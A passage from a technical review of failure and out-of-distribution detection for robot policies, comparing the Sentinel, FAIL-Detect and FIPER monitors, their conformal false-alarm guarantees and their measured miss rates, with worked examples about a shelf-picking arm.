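Collecting more successes can't remove the limit, because φ may use P itself. However, the theorem's Q depends on the score, so a different score might detect it easily.

One of their examples shows both points. The familiar inputs are pairs of independent standard normal numbers, and the score is the exact log-density, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. The foreign inputs are the same points moved onto the line where the two numbers are equal, each kept at its original distance from the origin. So the score can't distinguish the two distributions, even though familiar points land on that line with probability zero. Checking whether the two numbers are equal would catch every foreign point with no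 false alarms, but only someone who already suspected that pattern would think to check.

### Low false alarms, high misses

Many detectors use the internals of a classifier, trained to sort familiar pictures into categories, instead of a generative model. Some measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label, and others measure how far a picture's features (the numbers the classifier computes from it) lie from those of the training pictures. Li and colleagues argue that both are the wrong thing to measure, because neither is the same as whether the picture is foreign.

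They tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, which is one-class calibration at a 5% false alarm rate. On average, the methods based on label uncertainty missed more than 60% of the foreign pictures. On striped textures, these methods did about as well as chance, because the classifiers were as sure about the stripes as about familiar photographs. The methods also gave high uncertainty to familiar photographs that showed several objects.

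Feature distances failed for a different reason when Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not rewarded features that separate dogs from cats. With the large classifiers, they raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by using only the most useful feature directions. But they needed the foreign pictures to find those directions, and the directions that worked for one collection did worse on others.

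They call the flaw fundamental, which seems fair for the guarantee but a little strong for practice, since results vary a lot between datasets and training on more varied data generally helps. Robots add a further gap, because an unfamiliar pick may still succeed.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

If no score works against everything, detection needs assumptions about which data can occur. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if an algorithm that sees only familiar examples approaches the best rule in its class, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of familiar and foreign distributions. They prove that if every pair is permitted, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial class of rules.

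Even without overlap, if the number of possible inputs is infinite, detection remains unlearnable for rule classes of limited flexibility, such as ordinary neural networks. If the number is finite, detection can become learnable, but only by memorisation, as in the model with a million rollouts.

Fang and colleagues also found an exact condition for cases with finitely many possible familiar distributions. A single rule must be close to optimal both for the familiar inputs and for every foreign distribution that could accompany them. For the shelf arm, one alarm rule would have to be close to optimal for dropped jars, knocked boxes and every other failure on a list that someone has to write.

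In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) dropped the limit on flexibility and let the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Even if the distributions don't overlap, detection is still unlearnable without further assumptions. If one run in five is a failure, no method can guarantee an overall error rate below 16%, while a detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 20%. They then worked out how further assumptions would change this result.

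| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Is detection learnable? | Meaning for the shelf arm |
|---|---|---|
| A known minimum gap between familiar and foreign inputs | Yes | Every failed pick differs from every successful one by at least a known amount |
| A known limit on how sharply the density of either group changes | Yes | Successes thin out gradually as picks come closer to failing, or failures do so as picks come closer to succeeding |
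| Familiar inputs form a convex region | No, with two or more measurements | Any blend of two successful picks would also succeed |
| A convex region, with inputs spread through it rather than piled up on its edge | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every case | As above, and borderline successes are not the usual kind |

In the two rows with a plain yes, a developer can choose the number of examples in advance only if the successes lie in a region of known, limited size.

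Convexity is the easiest assumption to reject. An arm can reach a jar by passing to the left or right of a box, and the average of the two paths goes through the box. Smoothness is more plausible, but a grip can hold at one position and slip a millimetre further on. If the policy often grips close to that edge, successes stay common right up to where failures begin.

The gap assumption allows a simple detector that draws a ball with the radius of the gap around each successful pick in the data and flags everything outside the balls. No failure can fall inside a ball, so the detector misses none, but it raises false alarms. If each pick has two measurements that run from 0 to 1, successes are spread evenly over that square, and the gap is 0.1, the detector still flags about a quarter of new successes with 50 successes in the data. With ten measurements, each ball covers so little of the space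 that getting the false alarm rate down to 5% would take at least 3.7 billion successes. The developer also has to know the gap, which can't be learned from successful picks alone because it depends on the failures.

### What unlabelled runs can add

The other option is to use unlabeled runs from ordinary work, which mix successes and failures. Blanchard and colleagues showed (see the previous section) that comparing these runs with known successes leads to the best possible test, whatever the failures look like.

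If the mixture contains no failures, the method compares two identical distributions, and the resulting detector does no better than guessing. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a small number of artificial points, spread evenly over the space. If real failures are present, they outweigh these points. If not, the method flags regions where successes are rare. For the arm, this again assumes that failures are spread evenly.

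Unlabelled runs can also measure a detector that already exists. Alarms come from successes and from failures, so

overall alarm rate = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × detection rate,

where π is the share of runs that fail. Suppose the arm's detector has a false alarm rate of 4% and raises an alarm on 9.6% of ordinary runs. If the warehouse counts the objects in the bin at the end of the day and finds that 10% of picks failed, the detection rate is (9.6 − 0.9 × 4)/10, or 60%. Nobody has had to say which picks failed. The estimate is sensitive, though. If the true false alarm rate on those days were 5% instead of 4%, the detection rate would be 51%, and calibration on a few dozen successes rarely fixes the false alarm rate that closely.

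Without the count from the bin, the same figures barely limit the share of failures the detector could have caught. At least 5.8% of the runs must have failed, since fewer failures could not explain the extra alarms. The figures set no upper limit on π, the share of runs that failed, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper limit holds for every distribution, apart from special cases such as a finite set of possible inputs. The detector caught all the failures if 5.8% of runs failed, but just under 10% of them if nearly all runs failed.

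## Sentinel: a consistency monitor that missed calm failures

Robot failure detectors can go wrong in the same way as the image models, by missing failures that look more ordinary than successes do. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports measured rates for such a case. The researchers, at Stanford and NVIDIA, built a monitor called Sentinel for diffusion policies, which produce actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One part of Sentinel is a score called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), with a threshold set from successful rollouts alone. The other is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The researchers added it to catch a kind of failure that STAC tends to miss.

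### How STAC scores a rollout

A diffusion policy predicts a sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first few, and then the policy predicts again from new camera data. In most of the tests, each prediction covered 16 steps and the robot carried out 4 of them, so successive predictions overlapped for 12 steps. STAC measures how much they disagree about those steps.

The policy is random and can produce many different sequences from the same camera data, so comparing one sequence from each prediction would confuse a change of plan with chance. STAC therefore draws a batch of sequences each time, 32 or 256 depending on the task, and computes a statistical distance between the two batches. One of the three distances the researchers tried is the maximum mean discrepancy:

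distance = (average similarity within the first batch) + (average similarity within the second batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

The similarity of two sequences x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/β), which is 1 for identical sequences and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant β sets how fast the similarity falls as the distance between the sequences grows.

Suppose the shelf arm has to carry a jar past a box and can go left or right. If the left-hand paths are all identical and very different from the right-hand ones, the distances are as follows.

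| First prediction | Next prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All left | All left | 0 |
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 2 |
| Stand still | Stand still | 0 |

The second row shows why a monitor should not simply measure how widely the actions scatter. An arm's predictions also scatter widely when it has two good options and nothing is wrong.

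STAC's score at any moment is the sum of all the distances so far, so slight jitter that would pass at any single step can add up to an alarm. A failed rollout also tends to run until the time limit, while a successful one can end early, so failures often have more terms in the sum. The extra length probably accounts for some of STAC's detections.

### The guarantee and its small print

Agia and colleagues prove the usual bound, that a new success sets off a false alarm with probability at most δ, their symbol for the level α. The sum can only grow, so a run sets off an alarm only if its final sum exceeds the threshold, and the bound then follows from the ranking argument. They add that a run that sets off a warning is therefore likely to be a failure, but this also depends on how often the robot fails.

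The proof in the appendix includes the "+ 1" correction, but the description of the experiments mentions only the 95th percentile. With the real robot's ten calibration rollouts, the corrected threshold would be infinite, so STAC could never raise an alarm. It did raise alarms in that experiment, so its threshold can't have been the one in the proof. Ten rollouts can support a false-alarm bound of 9.1% at best, and that assumes the threshold was the largest of the ten scores. Many statistics packages interpolate instead, which would put the 95th percentile between the two largest scores. The ranking argument would then give a bound of only 2/11, or 18%.

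### Erratic failures

The researchers divide failures into two types. In an erratic failure, the policy's predictions keep changing. For example, the robot may switch between two plans and collide with something as a result. In a task-progression failure, the predictions are steady but don't solve the task.

The main test of erratic failures was Close Box, a simulated task in which two mobile arms must close the three lids of a box within 24 seconds. The policy succeeded 91% of the time with boxes of familiar sizes and 41% with unfamiliar ones. STAC caught 99% of the failures, with a true negative rate of 94%.

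The false alarm rate on unfamiliar boxes alone was 7%, which is good for conditions the guarantee doesn't cover. Three rival scores that measured how far the camera data were from the calibration data flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. They detected that the box was new, but the developer needed to know whether the robot was failing.

Even for the kind of failure STAC is suited to detect, its miss rate depends on settings that successful runs don't help to choose. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position, the researchers varied how many steps the robot carried out before the next prediction. STAC caught 95% of failures with eight steps, 78% with four and 61% with two. They suggest that so little changes in two steps that successive predictions agree even when the robot is failing. The TNR stayed above 95% throughout, so someone with only successful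 rollouts would have seen no reason to prefer eight steps to two.

### Calm failures

The task-progression failures came from a second set of changes to Close Box and a new simulated task, Cover Object, in which two arms must lay a cloth over an object within 13 seconds. When the object was in an unfamiliar place, the policy tended to release the cloth before reaching the object. STAC caught 44% of the failures across the two tasks combined.

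The appendix reports the tasks separately, and their results differ widely. Its rounded percentages are consistent with 4 detections out of 34 failures in Cover Object and 34 out of 52 in Close Box, or 38 out of 86 overall. Using the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the last column of the table gives the distance between the average failure and the average success, in standard deviations, that would produce the same two rates. This is only a rough guide, since STAC's scores need not be normally distributed.

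| Test | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | 99% | 6% | 3.9 |
| Close Box, mostly calm failures | 65% | 3% | 2.3 |
| Cover Object, calm failures | 12% | 7% | 0.3 |

Raising alarms at random on 7% of rollouts in Cover Object would have caught about 7% of failures, so STAC was hardly better than chance.

The last row of the left-and-right table shows why. When an arm has stalled, its policy keeps predicting that it will stand still, so the distance between successive predictions is zero and the sum stops growing. An arm that is about to drop its cloth in the wrong place has an equally steady plan. The object's position affects the score only through the policy's predictions, and if the policy treats the wrong place as the right one, successive predictions agree. A successful arm usually adds to its score whenever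 it settles on one of several options. A calm failure can therefore score lower than a success, and no threshold on high scores will catch it.

Whether STAC catches a failure depends on whether the policy's predictions change, which isn't always obvious to someone watching. The PushT policy usually fails by getting stuck with the block at the wrong angle. STAC caught nearly all of those failures at the standard setting, even though they sound calm.

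The overall miss rate depends on the mix of failures. STAC detected 44% of calm failures and 99% of the others, so it would miss about 12% of all failures if one in five were calm and about 45% if four in five were. The threshold and the false alarm guarantee would be the same in both cases.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, found the same weakness in a different consistency score. They studied world action models, which predict future camera images along with actions, and measured how closely the predicted images matched the real ones. The match was usually closer in successful runs. In some tasks, such as turning on a tap, it was closer in failed runs, because a stalled robot leaves the scene nearly still and therefore easy to predict. The AUROC was 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for another, but only over tasks in which successes matched better on average.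 Selecting those tasks required labelled failures, so a developer who has only successes can't assume the score will perform as well.

Consistency scores can also become informative late in a rollout. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested one on a vision-language-action model, a general robot policy that takes images and a written instruction. The score can't be computed at the first prediction, because there is no earlier prediction to compare it with, and it became informative only around the eighth step. By about the twelfth it was among the best signals, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.79, but little of the rollout was left to intervene in. The result comes from one trained model under one change of conditions.

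### A second detector that watches the video

To catch calm failures, Agia and colleagues gave a vision-language model the elapsed time, the time limit, a written description of the task and a video of the rollout so far, at about one frame per second. The prompt tells the model to write its own questions about the robot's movements, answer them, assess whether the robot can still finish in time, and end with "ok" or "failure". They queried the model twice per rollout, and GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. They consider this delay acceptable because a robot that is calmly failing to make progress is less urgent than one about to hit something.

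The video was essential. Given only the latest image in Close Box, GPT-4o flagged every successful rollout, because it couldn't tell from one picture that the lids had been open and were now closed. The best model also varied by task. GPT-4o was the most reliable in Close Box but flagged 95% of successes in Cover Object, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better. These are 2024 models, and newer ones would probably do better. False alarms also show up in successful rollouts, so a developer can find them before deployment.

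Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. It caught 93% of the calm failures, compared with 44% for STAC alone, but its false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. The rounded 93% matches 80 of the 86 calm failures, so both detectors missed six. In Close Box, where the failures were erratic, Sentinel caught all of them and STAC alone caught 99%, but the false alarm rate rose from 6% with STAC to 13% with Sentinel.

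Sentinel was also tested on a real mobile arm that had to push a chair under a table. The policy had learned the task from 15 videos of people doing it. The test consisted of ten successful and ten failed rollouts.

| Detector | Failures caught, of 10 | Successes flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 | 1 |
| Vision-language model (GPT-4o) | 9 | 0 |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 | 1 |

Catching ten out of ten failures is encouraging, but a detector that misses 26% of such failures would still catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. The chair also tended to fail in ways both detectors are suited to catch, swinging off to one side while the policy became erratic, so this test provides little evidence about calm failures on real hardware.

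### Knowledge of one kind of failure

The vision-language model improves detection because it adds information that the calibration rollouts don't contain. A written task description rules out most of the splits in the earlier argument with a million rollouts, since a rollout that leaves the object uncovered can't be a success. But the researchers could only measure how reliably the model applies the description to a video by testing it on failures they had produced themselves.

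Sentinel has a weaker guarantee than STAC. The proposition covers only STAC, and the researchers make no claim about the combination of the two detectors, whose false alarm rate could be as high as the sum of their individual rates. Joint calibration, which they leave to future work, could restore a bound on false alarms but could not provide one on misses.

They also write that their two categories may not be exhaustive. Every failure fits one of them by definition, since one is the complement of the other, but both detectors can miss the same failure. If the shelf arm smoothly picks a jar of the right shape with the wrong label, the predictions will be steady, so STAC won't flag them, and the video may look like a correct pick. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise concludes that no single method detects every failure, since consistency checks observe only the policy's outputs and progress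 monitoring requires an understanding of the task.

Adding more detectors, for labels, cracked glass and so on, is probably the right approach for a robot with a few well-known ways of failing, but they would still cover only failures that somebody had thought of. Their false alarms also add up. Ten detectors that each flag 5% of successes would together flag 40% if they were independent, and 50% if their false alarms never coincided. Holding the total to 5% would mean running each detector at 0.5%, which takes at least 199 calibration successes and raises every threshold, so each detector misses more of the failures it was added for.

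Agia's 2026 thesis includes the Sentinel work as a chapter. The thesis repeats the 2024 paper's warning that a guarantee on catching failures requires failed rollouts or assumptions about unfamiliar situations, and it adds no such guarantee.

The thesis proposes using learned simulators of the world to test policies under rare and dangerous conditions. This might help with missed failures, although the thesis doesn't connect it to calibration. A good simulator could produce failed rollouts without physical damage, and a developer could calibrate on those. The resulting bound on misses would hold for simulated failures, but for real ones only to the extent that the simulator accurately reproduces how real robots fail.

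## FAIL-Detect: nine scores, one kind of guarantee, different miss rates

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, by researchers at the Toyota Research Institute, compares nine of the many scores that a developer could calibrate on successful runs, including STAC. The paper's framework, FAIL-Detect, learns a score from successful demonstrations and then uses successful rollouts to set a threshold that changes during the run. The premise is that a failed run is out-of-distribution because a policy trained by imitation learns only from successes.

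The nine scores differ in what they read and in what makes them rise.

| Score | Reads | Rises when |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observations | A network that turns familiar observations into noise does so badly |
| logpO | Observations | The observation is improbable under a learned density |
| NatPN | Observations | A model that also estimates its own confidence is unsure about the observation |
| DER | Observations and actions | A similar model is unsure which action fits the observation |
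| RND | Observations and actions | A network trained to copy a fixed random network copies it badly |
| CFM | Observations | The path from observation to noise bends instead of running straight |
| SPARC | Actions | The planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | Actions | Successive action plans disagree |
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | The observation lies far from 64 typical points in the training data |

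An observation here is a list of numbers describing the camera images and the robot's joints over the last two time steps. The first six scores need a trained network, but the last three, which the researchers call post-hoc, do not.

### How logpZO works

The researchers' own score, logpZO, was most often the best. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to carry data points along straight lines to random noise. In the simulated Square task, where a robot arm puts a square nut on a peg, each observation O has 274 numbers.

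1. Pair each observation O from the demonstrations with a random draw Z of the same length from the standard normal distribution.
2. Train a network f on points along the line between them, O + s(Z − O) for s between 0 and 1, to predict the direction Z − O.
3. When the robot runs, take a single step from the new observation: Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
4. The score is ‖Ẑ‖², the sum of the squares of the numbers in Ẑ.

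The researchers reason that a familiar observation should land on something that looks like normal noise, while a strange one should land far from zero, where that noise has low density. With a single step, however, a perfectly trained network would give Ẑ = 0 for every familiar observation. At s = 0 the network receives only O, and Z was drawn independently of it, so the best prediction of Z − O is −O. In one dimension, an observation of 3 would get the prediction −3 and a score of 0. If nothing in the training data resembled 10 and the network predicts −7 for it, then Ẑ = 10 − 7 = 3 and the score is 3² = 9.

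In this form, logpZO measures the network's error on a new input, much as RND does. Networks usually have larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, which is presumably why the score works. But the error need not be larger on a failure, and "return the input with its sign flipped" is an easy rule to extend to new inputs.

The score took about 0.04 seconds per time step in Square, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which has to sample 256 action plans.

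### A limit that follows the run

Some phases of a task naturally score higher than others, and a constant threshold does not adjust for this. Gripping a jar may score higher than carrying it, even when both go well. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a functional conformal band, a method that Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021) developed in *The Importance of Being a Band* for data that consist of whole curves. Here each curve is one rollout's score over time.

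The developer splits the successful calibration rollouts into groups A and B, with N rollouts in group B, then computes the band as follows.

1. Average the scores of group A at each time t. This is the mean curve μ(t).
2. Choose a width function s(t), using group A only. It can be constant, or it can be the largest distance from the mean curve at time t among the less extreme rollouts in A.
3. For each rollout j in group B, find its largest excess over the mean curve, measured in widths: D_j = max over t of (score_j(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).
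4. Let h be the k-th smallest of these N numbers, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.
5. Raise an alarm when the score at any time t exceeds μ(t) + h·s(t).

The appendix on FAIL-Detect prints the difference in step 3 with the wrong sign, since an upper limit only makes sense if the mean is subtracted from the score. The original method uses absolute differences and gives both a lower and an upper limit, but FAIL-Detect keeps only the upper one.

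Suppose the mean scores for the shelf arm are 2 while reaching, 6 while gripping and 2 while lifting, with widths of 0.5, 2 and 0.5. Group B has 19 successes, so at the 5% level h is the largest of their excesses. Say it is 1.5 and came from a grip. The limits, each the mean plus 1.5 widths, are then 2.75, 9 and 2.75. The band catches a failing pick whose score reaches 4.5 while lifting. A constant threshold from the same 19 picks would be 9, and a band of constant width would have a limit of 5 during lifting, so both would miss it.

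If a new success is exchangeable with the successes in group B, its score is guaranteed to stay at or below the limit throughout the rollout with probability at least 1 − α. The same ranking argument proves this, because the score stays within the band exactly when the rollout's largest excess D is at most h, and each rollout has a single D that can be ranked among the N others. Diquigiovanni and colleagues note that fitting the width function to group B would break exchangeability and therefore the guarantee.

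Setting a separate limit for each moment would not give the intended coverage of a whole run. In simulations with 18 curves, bands built from 90% limits at each point contained a whole new curve only 41% of the time in one test and 5% in another. Conformal bands contained it about 90% of the time in both.

Splitting the data leaves fewer successes for the ranking, which uses only group B. Some of FAIL-Detect's hardware bands used 10, 13 or 16 successes for the width, fewer than the 19 that a 5% level requires. Even with the largest excess as the limit, those sample sizes can only bound the false alarm rate at 9.1%, 7.1% and 5.9%, respectively.

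### Detection rates under the same bound

In the comparison, eight of the scores used these bands, while STAC kept its own constant conformal threshold. Every score therefore had the same kind of guarantee about false alarms.

The researchers tested the scores on four simulated tasks, using 1,000 rollouts of the main policy per task in familiar conditions and 2,000 in which the camera jumped 10 centimetres upwards partway through. On a real two-armed robot, which folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, they used at most 50 rollouts per condition. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot.

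These averages use the best score in each setting. A balanced accuracy of 76% means that the false alarm and miss rates add up to 48%, so a detector with 5% false alarms would miss 43% of failures. Picking the best score for each setting also required labelled failures. logpZO came first in at least nine of sixteen simulated comparisons and STAC in four, but a developer with only successful runs would not know which score was best for their setting.

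The researchers show TPR and TNR as bar charts, but for RND and STAC in simulation they also print a weighted accuracy, from which approximate detection rates can be calculated. Weighted accuracy is β × TPR + (1 − β) × TNR, where β is the share of rollouts that succeed. In Square the policy succeeded 90% of the time, so STAC's weighted accuracy of 0.38 equals 0.9 × TPR + 0.1 × TNR. Whatever the TNR, STAC must have caught between 31% and 42% of the failures. The table assumes a TNR of 95%, which calibration is meant to achieve in familiar conditions.

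| Task, familiar conditions | Failed rollouts | RND with band | STAC, constant threshold | STAC with band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (nut on a peg) | about 100 | 65% | 32% | 74% |
| Transport (two arms pass a hammer) | about 150 | 82% | 34% | 36% |
| Toolhang (assemble a frame) | about 230 | 21% | 5% | 20% |
| Can (move a can to a bin) | about 20 | 90% | 30% | 20% |

The assumption matters little. If only 80% of successes had passed in Toolhang, RND's detection rate would be 25% instead of 21%.

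RND had the same nominal bound in all four tasks, but it missed roughly 10% of failures in one and 79% in another. STAC had caught 99% of the mostly erratic failures in Close Box, but in the FAIL-Detect experiments it caught only about 5% of failures in Toolhang, no more than random alarms would catch at the same false alarm rate. The researchers note that STAC and PCA-kmeans classified most of the 150 plotted Square rollouts as successes because failed and successful runs had similar scores.

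Changing the threshold also changes the miss rate, in a direction that is hard to predict. A time-varying band more than doubled STAC's detection rate in Square but lowered it in Can. Alarms came much earlier with the band. In Square, STAC's average alarm came at step 352 with a constant threshold and at step 119 with the band. Successful runs took 151 steps on average.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* gives a cleaner comparison, with counts reported for 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts. Every numerical score was calibrated on the same 19 successful rollouts per task, yet detection rates ranged from 1.6% to 95.6%.

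Three of the scores came from the same trained network, a world model that predicts what the camera will see next given the robot's commands. The results on wrist-camera images were as follows.

| Score from the same world model | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| How poorly the actual outcome fits the model's learned range of outcomes | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Distance between one predicted outcome and the actual one | 19.7% | 7.5% |
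| How widely the model's predictions scatter | 4.1% | 0% |

logpZO caught 61.9% on the same camera, with 2.5% false alarms. Time-varying bands adapted from FAIL-Detect raised that to 65.3%, but lowered the best score's detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5%.

### Successes that look abnormal

A robot may succeed in conditions it has never encountered or fail in familiar ones, so failure does not always coincide with being out-of-distribution.

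The Toyota researchers ran into the first problem on their real robot. They crumpled the towel before the start and put a blue spatula beside it. In the cleaning task, they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. When they kept the bands from the original conditions, most scores did worse, and the TNR was sometimes close to zero. With the crumpled towel, 29 of 50 attempts succeeded. A detector with a TNR of zero would interrupt all 29. If it also flagged every failure, its miss rate would be zero, which is one reason a low miss rate means little by itself.

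Their explanation is that many of these successes were slow or jittery and should perhaps count as failures. That may be right for some runs, but a slow or jittery run that folds the towel has still completed the task. Relabelling a run as a failure because the detector flagged it makes the detector right by definition.

FAIL-Detect also tests calibration on successes from each new condition, which restores the exchangeability that the guarantee needs. This requires knowing the condition in advance and collecting enough successes in it. Successes are hardest to collect under changed conditions, and some of the smallest calibration sets came from those conditions. The original bands still worked well enough after the simulated camera jump, so not every change requires recalibration.

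The problem is more serious for general-purpose policies, because people use them for their ability to cope with new situations. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a detector trained on both successes and failures, calls the assumption that any unseen scenario is a failure "overly restrictive" for vision-language-action models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* measures the effect. Its researchers calibrated on successes in the original conditions and then, in most of the tests, changed things such as the lighting, the camera position or the objects in the background. logpZO left only 58% of successes unflagged and RND only 54%, while a score based on disagreement between two copies of the policy left 81% unflagged.

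The comparison's average balanced accuracies, 64% for logpZO and 72% for the disagreement score, imply that logpZO caught about 70% of failures and the disagreement score about 63%. The disagreement score had the higher balanced accuracy because it raised fewer false alarms, so a developer who cared mainly about misses might still choose logpZO.

*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) tested five of FAIL-Detect's scores with two types of policy on a robot that carries a loose object on a flat plate as fast as it can. A run fails if the object falls off. The paper reports perfect recall and accuracy equal to precision, which means that the detectors flagged every rollout. If the calibration successes had been comparable to the test runs, the bound would have kept false alarms near its chosen level, so either the two sets must have differed or the thresholds must have come from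 some other procedure. *PREFAIL* concludes that such methods struggle to tell failures from successes in fast movement.

### Failures that look normal

The second break causes the missed failures. logpZO scores two time steps at a time rather than a complete rollout. If the shelf arm reaches for a jar, closes its fingers just short of it, backs off and tries again until time runs out, each pair of time steps may look like part of a normal pick.

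In the surgical-robot study, blood on the lens changed every image, and logpZO caught all 40 of these failures on the wrist camera. But it caught none of the 20 failures in which the robot's grip drifted sideways as it lowered a ring onto a post, 2 of 20 in which the ring slipped, and 1 of 10 in which the camera froze. A frozen camera repeats a picture that was normal when it was taken, so the score has nothing abnormal to detect. According to the study, a simple dedicated check may be enough for a fault like that.

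How a failure looks also depends on the task. logpZO caught all ten cases of sideways drift when the robot was inserting a shunt, a small tube, but missed all twenty in the ring task. Detection rates for each type of failure would therefore not transfer from one task to another.

The Toyota researchers noticed a related weakness in their learned scores, which sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the images. Such a score would be close to normal for an arm that had gripped the wrong jar.

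In at least one case, a detector seems to have flagged successes more often than failures. After the camera jump in the Can task, STAC with a time-varying band had a weighted accuracy of 0.05, and 84% of rollouts succeeded. If the reported accuracy is right, the detector caught at most about 6% of failures and flagged at least two-thirds of successes.

### The case for doing without failures

Like Römer and colleagues, the Toyota researchers argue that failures are too varied to list. A single policy for the Square task dropped the nut early, dropped it late, failed to pick it up, and set it on the peg at three different wrong tilts. A classifier trained on some of these failures might not recognise the others. Collecting examples also takes effort. The researchers cite an earlier project that gathered about 2,000 trajectories to train a failure classifier, although this took only about two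 hours because the robot could reset the scene itself.

Their results support the practical half of the claim. The scores were fitted without failure data, yet logpZO's alarms often came at moments a person would pick out, such as when the nut slipped from the gripper, two arms dropped a hammer between them, or the second fold of the towel went wrong. In simulation, the failures were the policy's own mistakes, some of them after the camera jump, which makes the test more convincing than one with staged faults. In the surgical study, the best detector missed 1.3% of the failures that the researchers induced and 12.2% of those that arose naturally.

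The argument doesn't cover the miss rate. Although nobody can list every way to fail, a developer can let the policy run, label the outcomes and count how many failures the detector flagged. The Toyota researchers did this to compare their scores, using about 500 failed rollouts across the four simulated tasks in familiar conditions alone.

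## FIPER: how the alarm rule trades false alarms for misses

Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its two detectors does. Römer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented FIPER (Failure Prediction at Runtime) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. FIPER also has two detectors, one for what the robot sees and one for what it plans to do, but it raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds at the same moment. FIPER requires both because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and can be briefly unsure in a run that goes well, so neither signal alone means failure.

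### Unfamiliar observations and scattered plans

The observation score uses random network distillation (RND). One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful rollouts. Those outputs are arbitrary, so the second network can match them only on inputs similar to its training data, and the distance between the two networks' outputs tends to grow as inputs become less familiar.

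FIPER gives both networks the output of the policy's image encoder instead of the raw camera images. On their project page, Römer and colleagues say this makes the score more robust to irrelevant changes. But the detector also can't detect anything the encoder leaves out. If the shelf arm's encoder ignores labels, a jar with the wrong label gets a normal score.

The second score, action-chunk entropy (ACE), measures how scattered the policy's plans are.

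1. Sample a batch of action sequences from the policy for the current observation.
2. For each future step, divide space into cells and compute the share p of the sampled gripper positions that fall in each cell. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in the calibration runs.
3. Compute the entropy of that step, −Σ p log₂ p.
4. Add up the entropies of all the steps in the sequence.

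Suppose the shelf arm samples 32 sequences, the cells are 2 cm wide, and the routes to the left and right of a box are 30 cm apart. At one future step, the entropy might be as follows.

| Sampled gripper positions | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All in one cell | 0 bits | under 1 cm |
| Half on the left route, half on the right | 1 bit | 15 cm |
| Spread evenly over eight cells in a row | 3 bits | 5 cm |

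The standard deviation is highest for the arm with two good options, while the entropy is highest for the arm whose direction is uncertain. Unlike ACE, STAC can also score a sudden commitment to one route as an inconsistency.

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent predictions, whereas STAC adds up the whole run so far. Römer and colleagues tested both approaches and concluded that the running total detects failed runs mainly because those runs last longer.

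Like STAC, ACE can miss calm failures. If all 32 positions cluster tightly at the wrong jar, they fall in one cell and the entropy is zero. FIPER's rule then raises no alarm, however strange the camera images are.

### Requiring both signals or accepting either

The "both" rule raises an alarm only when both detectors do, so if either detector flags at most a share α of successful picks, the combined rule does too. The detectors need not be independent. The combined rule also misses every failure that either detector misses, so its miss rate is at least as high as the higher of the two detectors' miss rates.

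Under the "either" rule, a failure goes unflagged only if both detectors miss it, so the miss rate is at most that of the better detector. But the false alarms can add up to 2α. If each detector has a 5% false alarm rate and misses 20% of failures, the possibilities are:

| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Both rates if the detectors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0–5% | 20–40% | 0.25% and 36% |
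| Either | 5–10% | 0–20% | 9.75% and 4% |

The 40% figure is based on the assumption that whenever both detectors flag a failure, they do so at the same time. FIPER raises an alarm only when the two alarms coincide, so it can miss a failure that both detectors flagged, for example if the images look strange in the third second and the plans scatter in the eighth.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* measured the effect of both rules on a detector that ran separately on two cameras. The wrist camera caught 95.6% of the 320 failures and the fixed camera caught 46.2%. Accepting an alarm from either camera caught 96.2%, two more failures than the wrist camera alone, while requiring alarms from both caught 45.6%, or 160 fewer than the wrist camera alone.

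The "both" rule usually raises fewer false alarms than α allows, so a developer could lower its thresholds. One way is to divide each score by a fixed scale, take the smaller of the two at each moment, and record the maximum of this smaller score over each calibration run. Ranking these maxima gives one conformal threshold for the pair, with a false alarm rate close to α rather than far below it. Taking the larger score instead gives a single threshold for the "either" rule and lowers its bound from 2α to α. Römer and colleagues calibrated the two thresholds separately. They also tried a weighted combination of the scores, which performed no better.

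### What the choice of threshold did

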